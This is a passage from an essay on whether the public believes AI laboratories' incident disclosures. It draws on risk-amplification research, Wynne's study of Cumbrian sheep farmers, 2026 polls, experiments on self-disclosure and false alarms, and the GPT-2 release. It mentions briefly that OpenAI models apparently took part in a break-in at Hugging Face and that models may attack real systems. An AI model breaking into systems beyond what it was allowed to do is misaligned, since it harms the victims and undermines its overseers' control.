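In the first, information about the event travels through what the researchers call stations, which include the scientists who assess the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, campaign groups, and people's friends and colleagues. Each station picks out part of what it receives, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a new version. The process can begin with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, under pressure over the pesticide EDB in food and water, concentrated on those two routes of exposure. It knew that leaded petrol was another significant source, but the press and public heard little about that.

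Kasperson and colleagues list four features of information that can increase alarm: how much of it there is, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it evokes, such as mushroom clouds. They also expected a press release from the nuclear industry to be much less credible than a statement by an independent scientist, unless something else about the message made up for its source.

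In the second stage, people interpret the information and decide how to respond. They use mental shortcuts, take cues from their political and social groups, and may come to avoid a place or technology that has acquired a stigma. They also consider what an event implies about the future, which the researchers call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider concern because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause widespread concern because people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. When an official resigns for reasons of conscience, the public may infer that managers are hiding a risk.

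People's responses then have effects of their own, which the researchers compare to ripples in a pond. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French rivals celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter. These effects can also change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdowns and restarts are the riskiest phases of operation. The researchers also describe hazards that society pays too little attention to, including smoking and indoor radon.

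This account is easier to apply after an event than before it. Kasperson and colleagues presented it as a starting point for a theory, and left open whether such a theory could predict which events would cause alarm. It still helps in deciding whom to suspect. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody but had high signal value, because people took it as a sign of what later models might do. Someone who thinks the story was hyped may be thinking of a headline, a politician's speech or a friend's summary, none of which OpenAI wrote. Journalists also drop details, so a company may have disclosed something that readers think it left out.

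### The sheep farmers near Sellafield

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied what happens when official advice comes from people with a poor record. His paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on long interviews with sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, where rain had deposited radioactive caesium from Chernobyl.

Scientists and ministers at first said the fallout would have negligible effects. On June 20, 1986, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the restrictions affected more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national total, on roughly 9,000 farms. In Cumbria the government soon narrowed the restricted area to about 150 farms, which were still restricted when Wynne wrote.

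The scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The acid peat of the hills doesn't, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating it. Officials advised farmers to hold on to their lambs, saying the levels would soon fall. Some who did lost their compensation because they hadn't sold within the required period.

The remaining restricted area formed a crescent near Sellafield, a large nuclear complex formerly called Windscale, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Many farmers suspected some of the caesium had come from there. Scientists replied that they could identify the source from the ratio of two forms of caesium, one of which decays much faster than the other. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The scientists told the farmers that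 the samples clearly pointed to Chernobyl.

When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire. The interviewers first thought the farmers hadn't answered the question, but then realized the farmers were explaining why they wouldn't take these institutions' word for anything to do with Sellafield. One farmer said, "it never comes out at the time". Someone who doubts a company's account of one AI incident because the company kept quiet about an earlier one is reasoning the same way.

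The farmers turned out to be partly right. Officials later accepted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. An institution's record can therefore be a useful guide when people can't check a claim for themselves. But it is a rough guide, because the farmers would have drawn the same conclusion from it even if all the caesium had come from Chernobyl.

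Farmers also asked the agriculture ministry for measurements of the high hills from before 1986. The ministry first sent a document with only later data, then older data from the coastal lowlands. The farmers concluded that officials were either hiding the figures or had never taken any measurements. Some suspected that officials had avoided taking measurements so that nobody could blame them later.

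Wynne noticed that the farmers accused the scientists of having known all along that the contamination would last, and also of being too arrogant to see their own ignorance. Taken literally, the two charges conflict, but he argued that they made sense as a defence of the farmers' identity and expertise against outsiders who ignored both. That may explain why people hold both suspicions, but it doesn't settle which is true. Investigators would need to search for hidden documents if they suspected a conspiracy, but examine the scientists' assumptions if they suspected overconfidence.

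The farmers judged the experts on more than their record. One official suggested that sheep might eat straw. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned, and the scientists later dropped the experiment for that reason. The scientists' certainty also counted against them, because hill farmers live with uncertainty. One of the farmers' union representatives remarked, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" Wynne listed seven tests that the farmers in effect applied, including whether predictions came true, whether experts took account of what local people knew, whether they admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for.

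Wynne's interviews can't show how common each view was. The farmers also had more at stake and more relevant knowledge than most people who read about AI. Most readers can't test a laboratory's claims against experience the way a shepherd can test a claim about straw, so they have to judge those claims more by the laboratory's record and interests.

### Knowledge, concern and honesty

Researchers who survey the public about risk have proposed many things that make people trust a source. Eiser and White think these reduce to the three that Peters, Covello and McCallum identified in 1997: whether the source seems knowledgeable, seems to care about the public, and seems open and honest.

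Their own postal surveys, about mobile phones and about building on former industrial land, produced a familiar ranking. People trusted scientists, doctors, friends and family most, and business and government least. Environmental groups and local activists came in between. Industry scores particularly badly on concern and honesty.

This pattern suggests a difficulty for an AI laboratory that reports an incident. The report will show technical knowledge, which people rarely doubt a company has. A sophisticated account of how a model escaped may make the company seem more clever without affecting whether people think it cares.

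### Whom Americans trust on AI

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is the closest among polls on AI to a direct test of the lobbying reading. It asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of these adults, 43% said the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public, 15% thought the two motives were equal, and 33% weren't sure. Almost two-thirds of those who gave an opinion therefore thought the proposals mainly served the companies.

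Some 89% of the same people supported compulsory disclosure of safety-test results for the most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. Since 89% and 43% add up to 132%, at least 32% of the sample must have both suspected the companies' motives and supported disclosure. Suspicion therefore did not make people think that safety results were worthless.

On a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, Verasight also asked which side people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe. Of the respondents, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. On safety disputes in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 16% wanted the companies to have it.

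People can prefer the government to the companies and still distrust it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll in which 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* puts the share of doubters at about two-thirds. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization. Few respondents thought either main party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on the issue. Readers may therefore doubt a government institute's incident disclosure even though the institute has no product to sell.

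Polls on "trust" in AI ask about different things. YouGov (2026) asked about AI in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked about the information AI produces. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about businesses that use AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* asked whether AI would act in the public interest.

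| Poll, 2026 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February | AI in general | 58% had little or no trust in it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Information that AI generates | 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time |
| Gallup | Businesses that use AI | 27% had at least some trust in them to use it responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 |
| Rutgers, July to August | AI's service to the public interest | 46% had confidence in it |

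None of these figures measures trust in what a laboratory says about its own models. Gallup's comes closest, but its "businesses" include banks and retailers that use chatbots. In Gallup's data, the share of people aged 18 to 29 with no trust at all in businesses on this matter rose from 29% to 41% in one year. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% of adults thought businesses were not open enough about how they use AI.

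Party loyalty may also affect the answers. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, that confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, although the overall level had barely changed. Majorities of both parties nevertheless wanted strict regulation.

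### Fear of AI and distrust of those who warn about it

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned about AI. Quinnipiac's September release, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development, not stop it.

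People can agree with AI companies' warnings without having learned of the danger from the companies, so agreement alone doesn't show that they believe the companies. They may have got the idea from films, independent scientists, trouble at work or their own use of a chatbot. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded roughly that the public does believe the companies' warnings, citing a Politico poll and writing that most Americans were "buying" what AI leaders said about the danger.

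Many adults must both fear AI and distrust the businesses that use it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were worried about human survival. In Gallup's survey, 27% had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, so about 73% did not. If both results describe the same population, between 46% and 73% of adults fall into both groups. The surveys took place at different times and have margins of error, but no plausible correction would eliminate the overlap.

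People can consistently distrust AI companies and think AI is dangerous, since they may think it is dangerous because untrustworthy companies are building it. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on Quinnipiac's September results, said Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm" than about future AI threatening humans. People with that worry would see a company's bad character as part of the danger.

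AI also differs from the older cases in what companies tell the public. The nuclear industry and the agriculture ministry said the public was safe, so people who distrusted them had a reason to be more afraid. AI companies often tell people that they are in danger. Distrust can then make people less afraid if they suspect hype, or more afraid if they suspect a cover-up. Both groups would tell a pollster that they don't trust the company.

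Research on food additives gives one reason to expect people to believe warnings more readily than reassurances. Eiser and White describe a study by Siegrist and Cvetkovich in which people were more inclined to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than one that it was safe. Later work found that bad news about colourings had a larger effect than good news only on people who already disliked them. For vitamins, which people like, good news tended to have more effect. Many Americans already think badly of AI, so the content of a laboratory's warning may make them more likely to believe it, even though its source makes them less likely to.

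### What the polls leave open

Most of these polls measured opinions of AI, companies or government in general. Someone who thinks that AI companies lobby for themselves could still accept one company's account of a break-in, especially if the victim had published its own. The Cumbrian farmers judged a specific claim about caesium by the general record of those who made it, so general distrust probably affects how people read incident reports, though the polls don't show how much.

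The surveys also don't show whether incidents change people's minds. Verasight's fieldwork ended almost a month before Hugging Face reported its break-in. Rutgers questioned 5,154 people between July 5 and August 1, a period that includes both Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. The share who said they were angry about AI had risen to 30%, from 19% in late 2024, but nearly two years of news came in between, including a great deal about jobs. Comparing people who answered before July 16 with those who answered after July 21 would be more informative, although the sample wasn't random and the two groups might differ in other ways.

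Comparing different pollsters' results is a poor way to tell whether the summer's incidents changed public concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view in February. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. However, 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the October poll picked one of three definite answers. Excluding the unsure respondents, Pew's figure rises to 75%. The two polls are therefore compatible with a rise in concern, a fall or no change.

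Support for disclosure is also easier to express in a poll than to act on. Verasight's respondents did not have to weigh published test results against the cost of producing them or the help they might give to attackers. People's behavior can differ from their stated trust. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of respondents had used AI to research topics that interested them, more than twice the share who thought they could usually trust its output.

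Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about it. Half of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge. When Rutgers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for the whole sample, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics.

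The 56% who had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic or the government may not have followed the dispute, but Wynne's work on Cumbrian farmers gives a reason not to assume they were indifferent. Many of the farmers had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they would not voice their suspicions to reporters. Wynne thought a quick survey would have recorded them as "don't knows". When they turned openly against the authorities after 1986, they seemed to have lost trust suddenly, but many had privately had doubts for years.

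## What experiments show about believing an interested source

Experiments give some evidence of whether people would believe an AI company more if it had less to gain, which surveys can't show. Researchers can give randomly chosen groups the same message and change only who delivers it or what people know about the speaker. Most of the relevant experiments used mock trials, company scandals or jars of coins, so their results apply to AI only where an AI company is in much the same position as the speaker in the experiment.

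### Speaking against one's own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read an argument about how powerful the courts should be, attributed to either a prosecutor or a criminal. The criminal had almost no effect when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. But he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Textbooks such as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* still cite the study.

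Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested the idea more generally in 1978. *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (Kotowski, 2004) describes their experiment, in which participants learned about a speaker's background and audience, then read a transcript of the speaker's talk. This information led some to expect the speaker to take the side that fitted that background, or the side the audience wanted to hear. When the speaker did the opposite, readers were more persuaded and rated the speaker as more honest, sincere and open-minded.

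A laboratory that announces that its model broke into another company seems to be speaking against its own interest too. But Eagly and colleagues gave participants clues to the speaker's likely bias, whereas people reading about AI have to guess at it. A reader who thinks a break-in scares customers away will take the announcement as an admission, while one who thinks it impresses investors will take it as a boast. Based on the experiment, we would expect these two readers to disagree about the company's honesty, but the results don't show which reader is right about the company's interests.

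Kotowski also retells a story from the psychologist Robert Cialdini about a waiter who earned bigger tips than his colleagues. When a customer ordered a dish, the waiter would confide that it wasn't good that night and suggest something slightly cheaper. Customers trusted him, ordered more and tipped more. People who read AI warnings as hype suspect that the company likewise accepts a small embarrassment because candour helps it sell. One anecdote proves little, but it shows that a statement can seem to go against the speaker's interests and still serve them.

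### Confessing before someone else tells

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal damaging evidence about their own client before the other side can, which psychologists call stealing thunder. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested this on mock jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*. In the first study, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out the damaging evidence, in another the prosecutor raised it, and in the third the defence raised it before the prosecutor did. In the second study, 148 students heard a negligence case in which damaging evidence about the plaintiff's key witness was left out, raised by the witness, or raised by the opposing lawyer. In both studies, the evidence did less harm when the side it hurt raised it first. The analysis suggested that raising it first made that side seem more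 credible, and that this affected the verdicts.

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that admitting the evidence worked even when the lawyer didn't play it down, whether or not the opposing lawyer also mentioned it. The tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors it had been used on them. It also seems to work only on mock jurors who are distracted or hurried. In a later experiment, early admission reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors who could not think carefully about the case.

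Researchers disagree about why confession helps. Dolnik and colleagues found that jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging, and that greater credibility did not explain the effect. Kotowski objected that neither team had shown its measure of credibility to be sound, but Kotowski's own experiment did not support its hypotheses. If confession makes an AI laboratory more credible, reporting one incident will also make people readier to believe its next report, but if confession makes the bad news seem milder, the public will underestimate the incident because of who announced it.

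### When companies confess

Most experiments on companies find that a company does better to reveal a problem itself than to let someone else reveal it. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three. In the first, 65 Dutch students read that a company's cholesterol drug could cause headaches, and could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. Of the 34 who read that the company had revealed the problem itself, 20 ordered the disc, compared with 4 of the 31 who read that an outside agency had revealed it. The later experiments also varied the company's past record, and revealing the problem then helped only companies with a poor reputation. One explanation is that people don't expect candour from such companies, so it makes more of an impression.

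That result suggests that AI companies should benefit from confessing, since so many Americans distrust them, but other experiments make this less certain. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that people who felt attached to a brand responded more favourably to its confession than people who did not, which seems to conflict with the first result. The two may be compatible, because a reputation that students have just read about differs from an attachment that customers have formed over years. *How to tell the crisis* (2025), which examined companies that reported their own legal violations, also found that the effect depended on the company's past record on social responsibility.

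Lee also found that confessing no longer helped when participants knew the company was trying to persuade them. The same thing happened when lawyers exposed the tactic in court. This is especially relevant to AI because critics are quick to call disclosures publicity stunts, and readers who see that criticism may give the laboratory no credit for coming forward. However, neither abstract reports that exposing the tactic left the confessor worse off than if someone else had told the story.

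Some people are suspicious of self-disclosure without any prompting. Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, asked 286 Koreans what they thought of companies that announce their own crises. Some called the practice selfish and irresponsible, and distrusted it because they distrusted all corporations. In a follow-up experiment with 426 people, participants still made more favourable ethical judgments when the company confessed than when others exposed the crisis. But to gain credibility, the company also had to take good corrective action. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that self-disclosure may not work equally well in every culture.

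Journalists decide what most people will hear about an incident. Arpan and Pompper (2003), in *Stormy Weather*, found that journalists rated spokespeople as more credible when their organization revealed a crisis first, but were also more interested in the story. A company that wants an incident forgotten may hesitate to disclose it, while one that wants attention would get both coverage and credibility. The experiment gives some support to the idea that an AI company could benefit from announcing its own incident, but it doesn't show that any company has done so for that reason.

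### What to say in a confession

An AI laboratory often has to announce an incident before it knows exactly what happened. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) tested whether speakers in this position could earn trust by explaining why they were disclosing an offence, rather than explaining the offence itself. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a banned donor, then rated his trustworthiness from 1 to 9.

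| How students learned of the donation | Average trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed it | 3.76 |
| Brian revealed it | 4.75 |
| Brian revealed it and explained why he was coming forward | 5.63 |
| Brian revealed it and explained how his team had found it | 5.73 |

Either explanation increased trust almost as much as the confession itself had. Giving both did not increase it further. The team pooled this experiment with five similar ones, for a total of 1,573 students, some of whom read about a negligent doctor. The gains in trust still appeared in the pooled results but were small, and some of the individual experiments had not found them. Neither explanation made the speaker seem more expert in the pooled results.

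These students rewarded statements that a dishonest politician could also have made. Brian said that he didn't want to break the public's trust, which anyone can say and nobody can check. A laboratory's account of how it discovered an incident is easier to check, because logs and emails can confirm whether its own monitoring raised the alarm or an outsider complained. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also point out that the true explanation may be unflattering. Someone may confess because an employee threatened to go public, or may have found the problem by luck after neglecting safety checks. A laboratory in that position has a reason to leave the explanation out, so readers could take a missing account of discovery as a mildly bad sign.

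People also give confessors more credit when nobody else was likely to uncover the offence, according to earlier research cited by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues. OpenAI announced its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public, when investigators might already have been on the way to identifying the source. Readers who noticed the timing had reason to give OpenAI less credit than they would give a laboratory that nobody was looking for.

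None of this research shows that confession is a company's best choice. In the typical pattern Kotowski describes, speakers do best when the bad news never comes out, worse when they reveal it themselves, and worst when somebody else does. Suppose a laboratory would lose 10 units of trust if others exposed an incident and 6 if it confessed. If it cared only about trust, it would do better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure was below 60%. Even laboratories whose public-relations advisers tell them about stealing thunder will therefore have a motive to hide incidents they think nobody will find.

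### Admitting a conflict of interest

The usual argument for requiring speakers to disclose what they stand to gain is that listeners can then make allowances. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that listeners did not discount biased advice as much as they should have, and that advisers who disclosed their interest gave more biased advice.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators and had them value six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and had a written suggestion from an adviser. They earned more the closer their guesses were to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate.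 The others earned more when it was high, and only some of their estimators received a note disclosing this.

The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What advisers earned money for | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion | Suggestion compared with the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
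| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Advisers thus exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about their incentive. Cain suggests that they may have done so to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

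The advisers who earned more from high estimates also privately valued the jars more highly than the other advisers did. That difference could easily have been chance, but it fits other research Cain cites, in which conflicts of interest more often biased people unconsciously than made them lie. Most people think of conflicts of interest as leading to deliberate corruption, so they may trust a speaker who seems sincere. An AI executive who sincerely believes a frightening announcement could still believe it partly because it suits the company.

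People also find it hard to ignore a number after learning that it is unreliable. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, with prizes for accuracy, and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions still strongly influenced their answers, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and the warnings made no significant difference.

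This result seems to conflict with the mock trials, in which exposing a tactic did cancel its effect. One possible explanation is that listeners who are warned about a speaker can lose goodwill towards the speaker but still have the speaker's numbers in mind. If so, a critic who calls an AI disclosure marketing may lower people's opinion of the company but leave their estimate of the danger almost unchanged. That would fit the polls in which many Americans both fear AI and distrust the businesses behind it, though those polls have other possible explanations.

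Admitting a conflict of interest doesn't backfire in every experiment. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some of them. But they argue that the encouraging experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the speaker is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, had advisers with reputations to protect describe coin jars to clients. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Those clients can switch advisers, but people who doubt a laboratory's account of an incident usually can't get another account from a rival that saw the same logs.

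The jar experiments concern speakers who admit a motive, not an event as in an incident disclosure, so they apply most directly to the short statements of interest that accompany some AI commentary, such as the Platformer columnist's note about being engaged to an Anthropic employee. Readers can learn from such a note which way the writer might lean, but not how far. The experiments don't justify hiding the engagement, because estimators who weren't told about their advisers' incentives also received inflated advice. A second account from someone without such a tie would help readers more than the note alone.

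### Saying nothing

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a game to test the theory of unraveling, which predicts that listeners assume the worst of a silent speaker. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses.

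If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, only a sender with a 1 might stay silent, and receivers would respond to silence by guessing 1. In the experiment, senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent, and senders on average predicted those guesses correctly, so they had good reason to withhold bad numbers. Suppose receivers guess 2 whenever a sender stays silent. A sender with a 2 then loses nothing by hiding it, and a sender with a 1 gains. If both hide their numbers, the average hidden number is 1.5, so the receivers are guessing too high.

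Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI laboratories because it seldom learns what they withheld, so it may well be too lenient towards those that report nothing. But every sender in the game had seen the number and could prove it at no cost. A laboratory with no incident to report is rarely in that position, so some leniency towards its silence is reasonable. The game applies better to narrower omissions, such as a date or count that a company must know but leaves out of a published report.

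### Warnings that come to nothing

Eiser and White expected people to lose patience with repeated false alarms, but their study covered only isolated ones. Critics of AI labs often cite OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 as a false alarm. The best evidence on repeated false alarms comes from weather forecasting.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a forecast and a recommendation, and the researchers varied how often the recommendation to salt proved unnecessary. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common or very rare. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided.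 Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) found a more serious effect outside the laboratory. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, they compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, meaning the share of past warnings that had been false. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where this rate was higher. A rate one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

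The two results are compatible. The road-salting experiment shows that small improvements may not be noticeable over a short series of decisions, while residents of tornado country have had years to form an opinion of the sirens. The tornado study isn't an experiment, though, so the areas may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. That makes the road-salting experiment better evidence about cause, although the tornado study provides better evidence about real consequences.

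AI warnings differ from both because the audience often can't tell whether an alarm was false. A resident can see that no tornado came. If a laboratory delays or restricts a model and nothing terrible happens, the danger may have been imaginary or the precaution may have worked, so sceptics will see a false alarm and the laboratory will see a success. Repeated false alarms can also make an AI company look dishonest, whereas they make forecasters look incompetent.

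The benefit of adding probabilities probably carries over better. "Our model may attack real systems" is hard to prove wrong, but readers can compare a figure for how often it did so in testing with later results. The UK AI Security Institute included such a figure in its report on the July tests.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

A common complaint about AI companies' warnings is that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

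Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them considerably more throughout. This counts against one version of the criti-hype argument, in which every dramatic warning reduces people's concern about bias, fraud or lost jobs. It doesn't settle whether such warnings distract newspapers and legislators, who have limited space and time. A few headlines in an experiment may also affect people differently from years of coverage.

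The experiments varied what the headlines warned about but not who gave the warning, so they can't show whether people would have been less worried if they had known the warning came from a company selling AI.

### Questions that no experiment has settled

None of these experiments used an AI incident report, so none compared how people react to the same account of an AI break-in when it comes from the laboratory, the victim, a government institute or an outside researcher. Fennis and Stroebe's result suggests that a distrusted laboratory would gain by reporting first, but the drug company in their first experiment was admitting to a defect. A model's break-in at a well-defended company is bad but also impressive, and the research on confession does not cover bad news that also advertises the product.

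None of these experiments tested how accusations of hype affect people's beliefs. The accusation could make readers think that the event never happened, that it happened but was minor, or only that the company is cynical. The difference matters because readers who only think worse of the company will still take precautions against its model. An experimenter could test this by showing half the readers of an incident report a critic's comment that it was marketing, then asking all of them separately whether the event happened, how dangerous it was, and what they think of the company.

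The experiments on confession mostly measured opinions after a single announcement, so they provide little evidence about how readers respond to later corrections. AI companies have revised their accounts of several incidents, and readers might take a revision as a sign of honesty or as proof that the first version hid something. It is also unknown how much an outside investigator's confirmation would add to the credibility of a laboratory's own report, or whether people who already distrust the laboratory would assume it had chosen a friendly investigator.

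Even good answers to these questions would show what people believe, but not whether they are right to believe it. The mock jurors who forgave a defendant for confessing early had heard the same damaging evidence as those who did not. The coin-jar game is more useful here because the researchers knew what was in the jars and could tell who was wrong. An equivalent test for AI would give readers reports of incidents that investigators have since settled, some exaggerated and some understated, and measure how well they could tell which were which.

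## Warnings read as hype, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

People who call an AI warning hype may mean that the company exaggerated what its model can do, that the model has the ability but the company exaggerated the harm it would cause, or that the company warned years too early about harm they expect from a later model. Critics dismissed the three warnings below as hype, and there is now enough evidence to judge which of these mistakes, if any, the companies made.

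### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. The company withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and released only a version about 8% of the size.

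OpenAI's post was more tentative than the news coverage. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an "experiment", wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The post does not contain the words "too dangerous", but Wired put them in a headline and others repeated them. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said that it had not known GPT-2 was dangerous but had not been sure it was safe, and that it was more worried about text generators in general. The Next Web still partly blamed OpenAI for the coverage, because the company's email to journalists had mixed news about GPT-2 with a discussion of the ethics of releasing any model.

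Most academic specialists in language processing disliked the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. One machine-learning academic, writing at Zeus News, called GPT-2 good work but "science-as-usual", an advance that any of dozens of laboratories might make within a month or two. If so, withholding it would not protect anyone for long. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), "We're still very far away from the risks." Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, thought the compromise slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run.

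OpenAI's handling of the press gave critics their best evidence of hype. A few journalists tried the full model under embargo before the announcement, but the researcher Matt Gardner knew of no researchers who had seen it. A lab worried only about misuse would have had more reason to show the model to people who could assess the risk. OpenAI's post also ended by inviting readers excited about language models to apply for jobs. The digital-rights group EFF called for public education about AI's abilities instead of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats".

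People who worked on AI policy reacted more warmly, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Howard, who founded the AI company fast.ai, also told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it poorly.

OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 about a quarter of the full size in May, a half-size version in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, others had reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, made an open version. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his own, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

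With the final release, OpenAI published its partners' findings. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version, public since August, scored 6.72, so anyone could already generate text almost as convincing as the full model's. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

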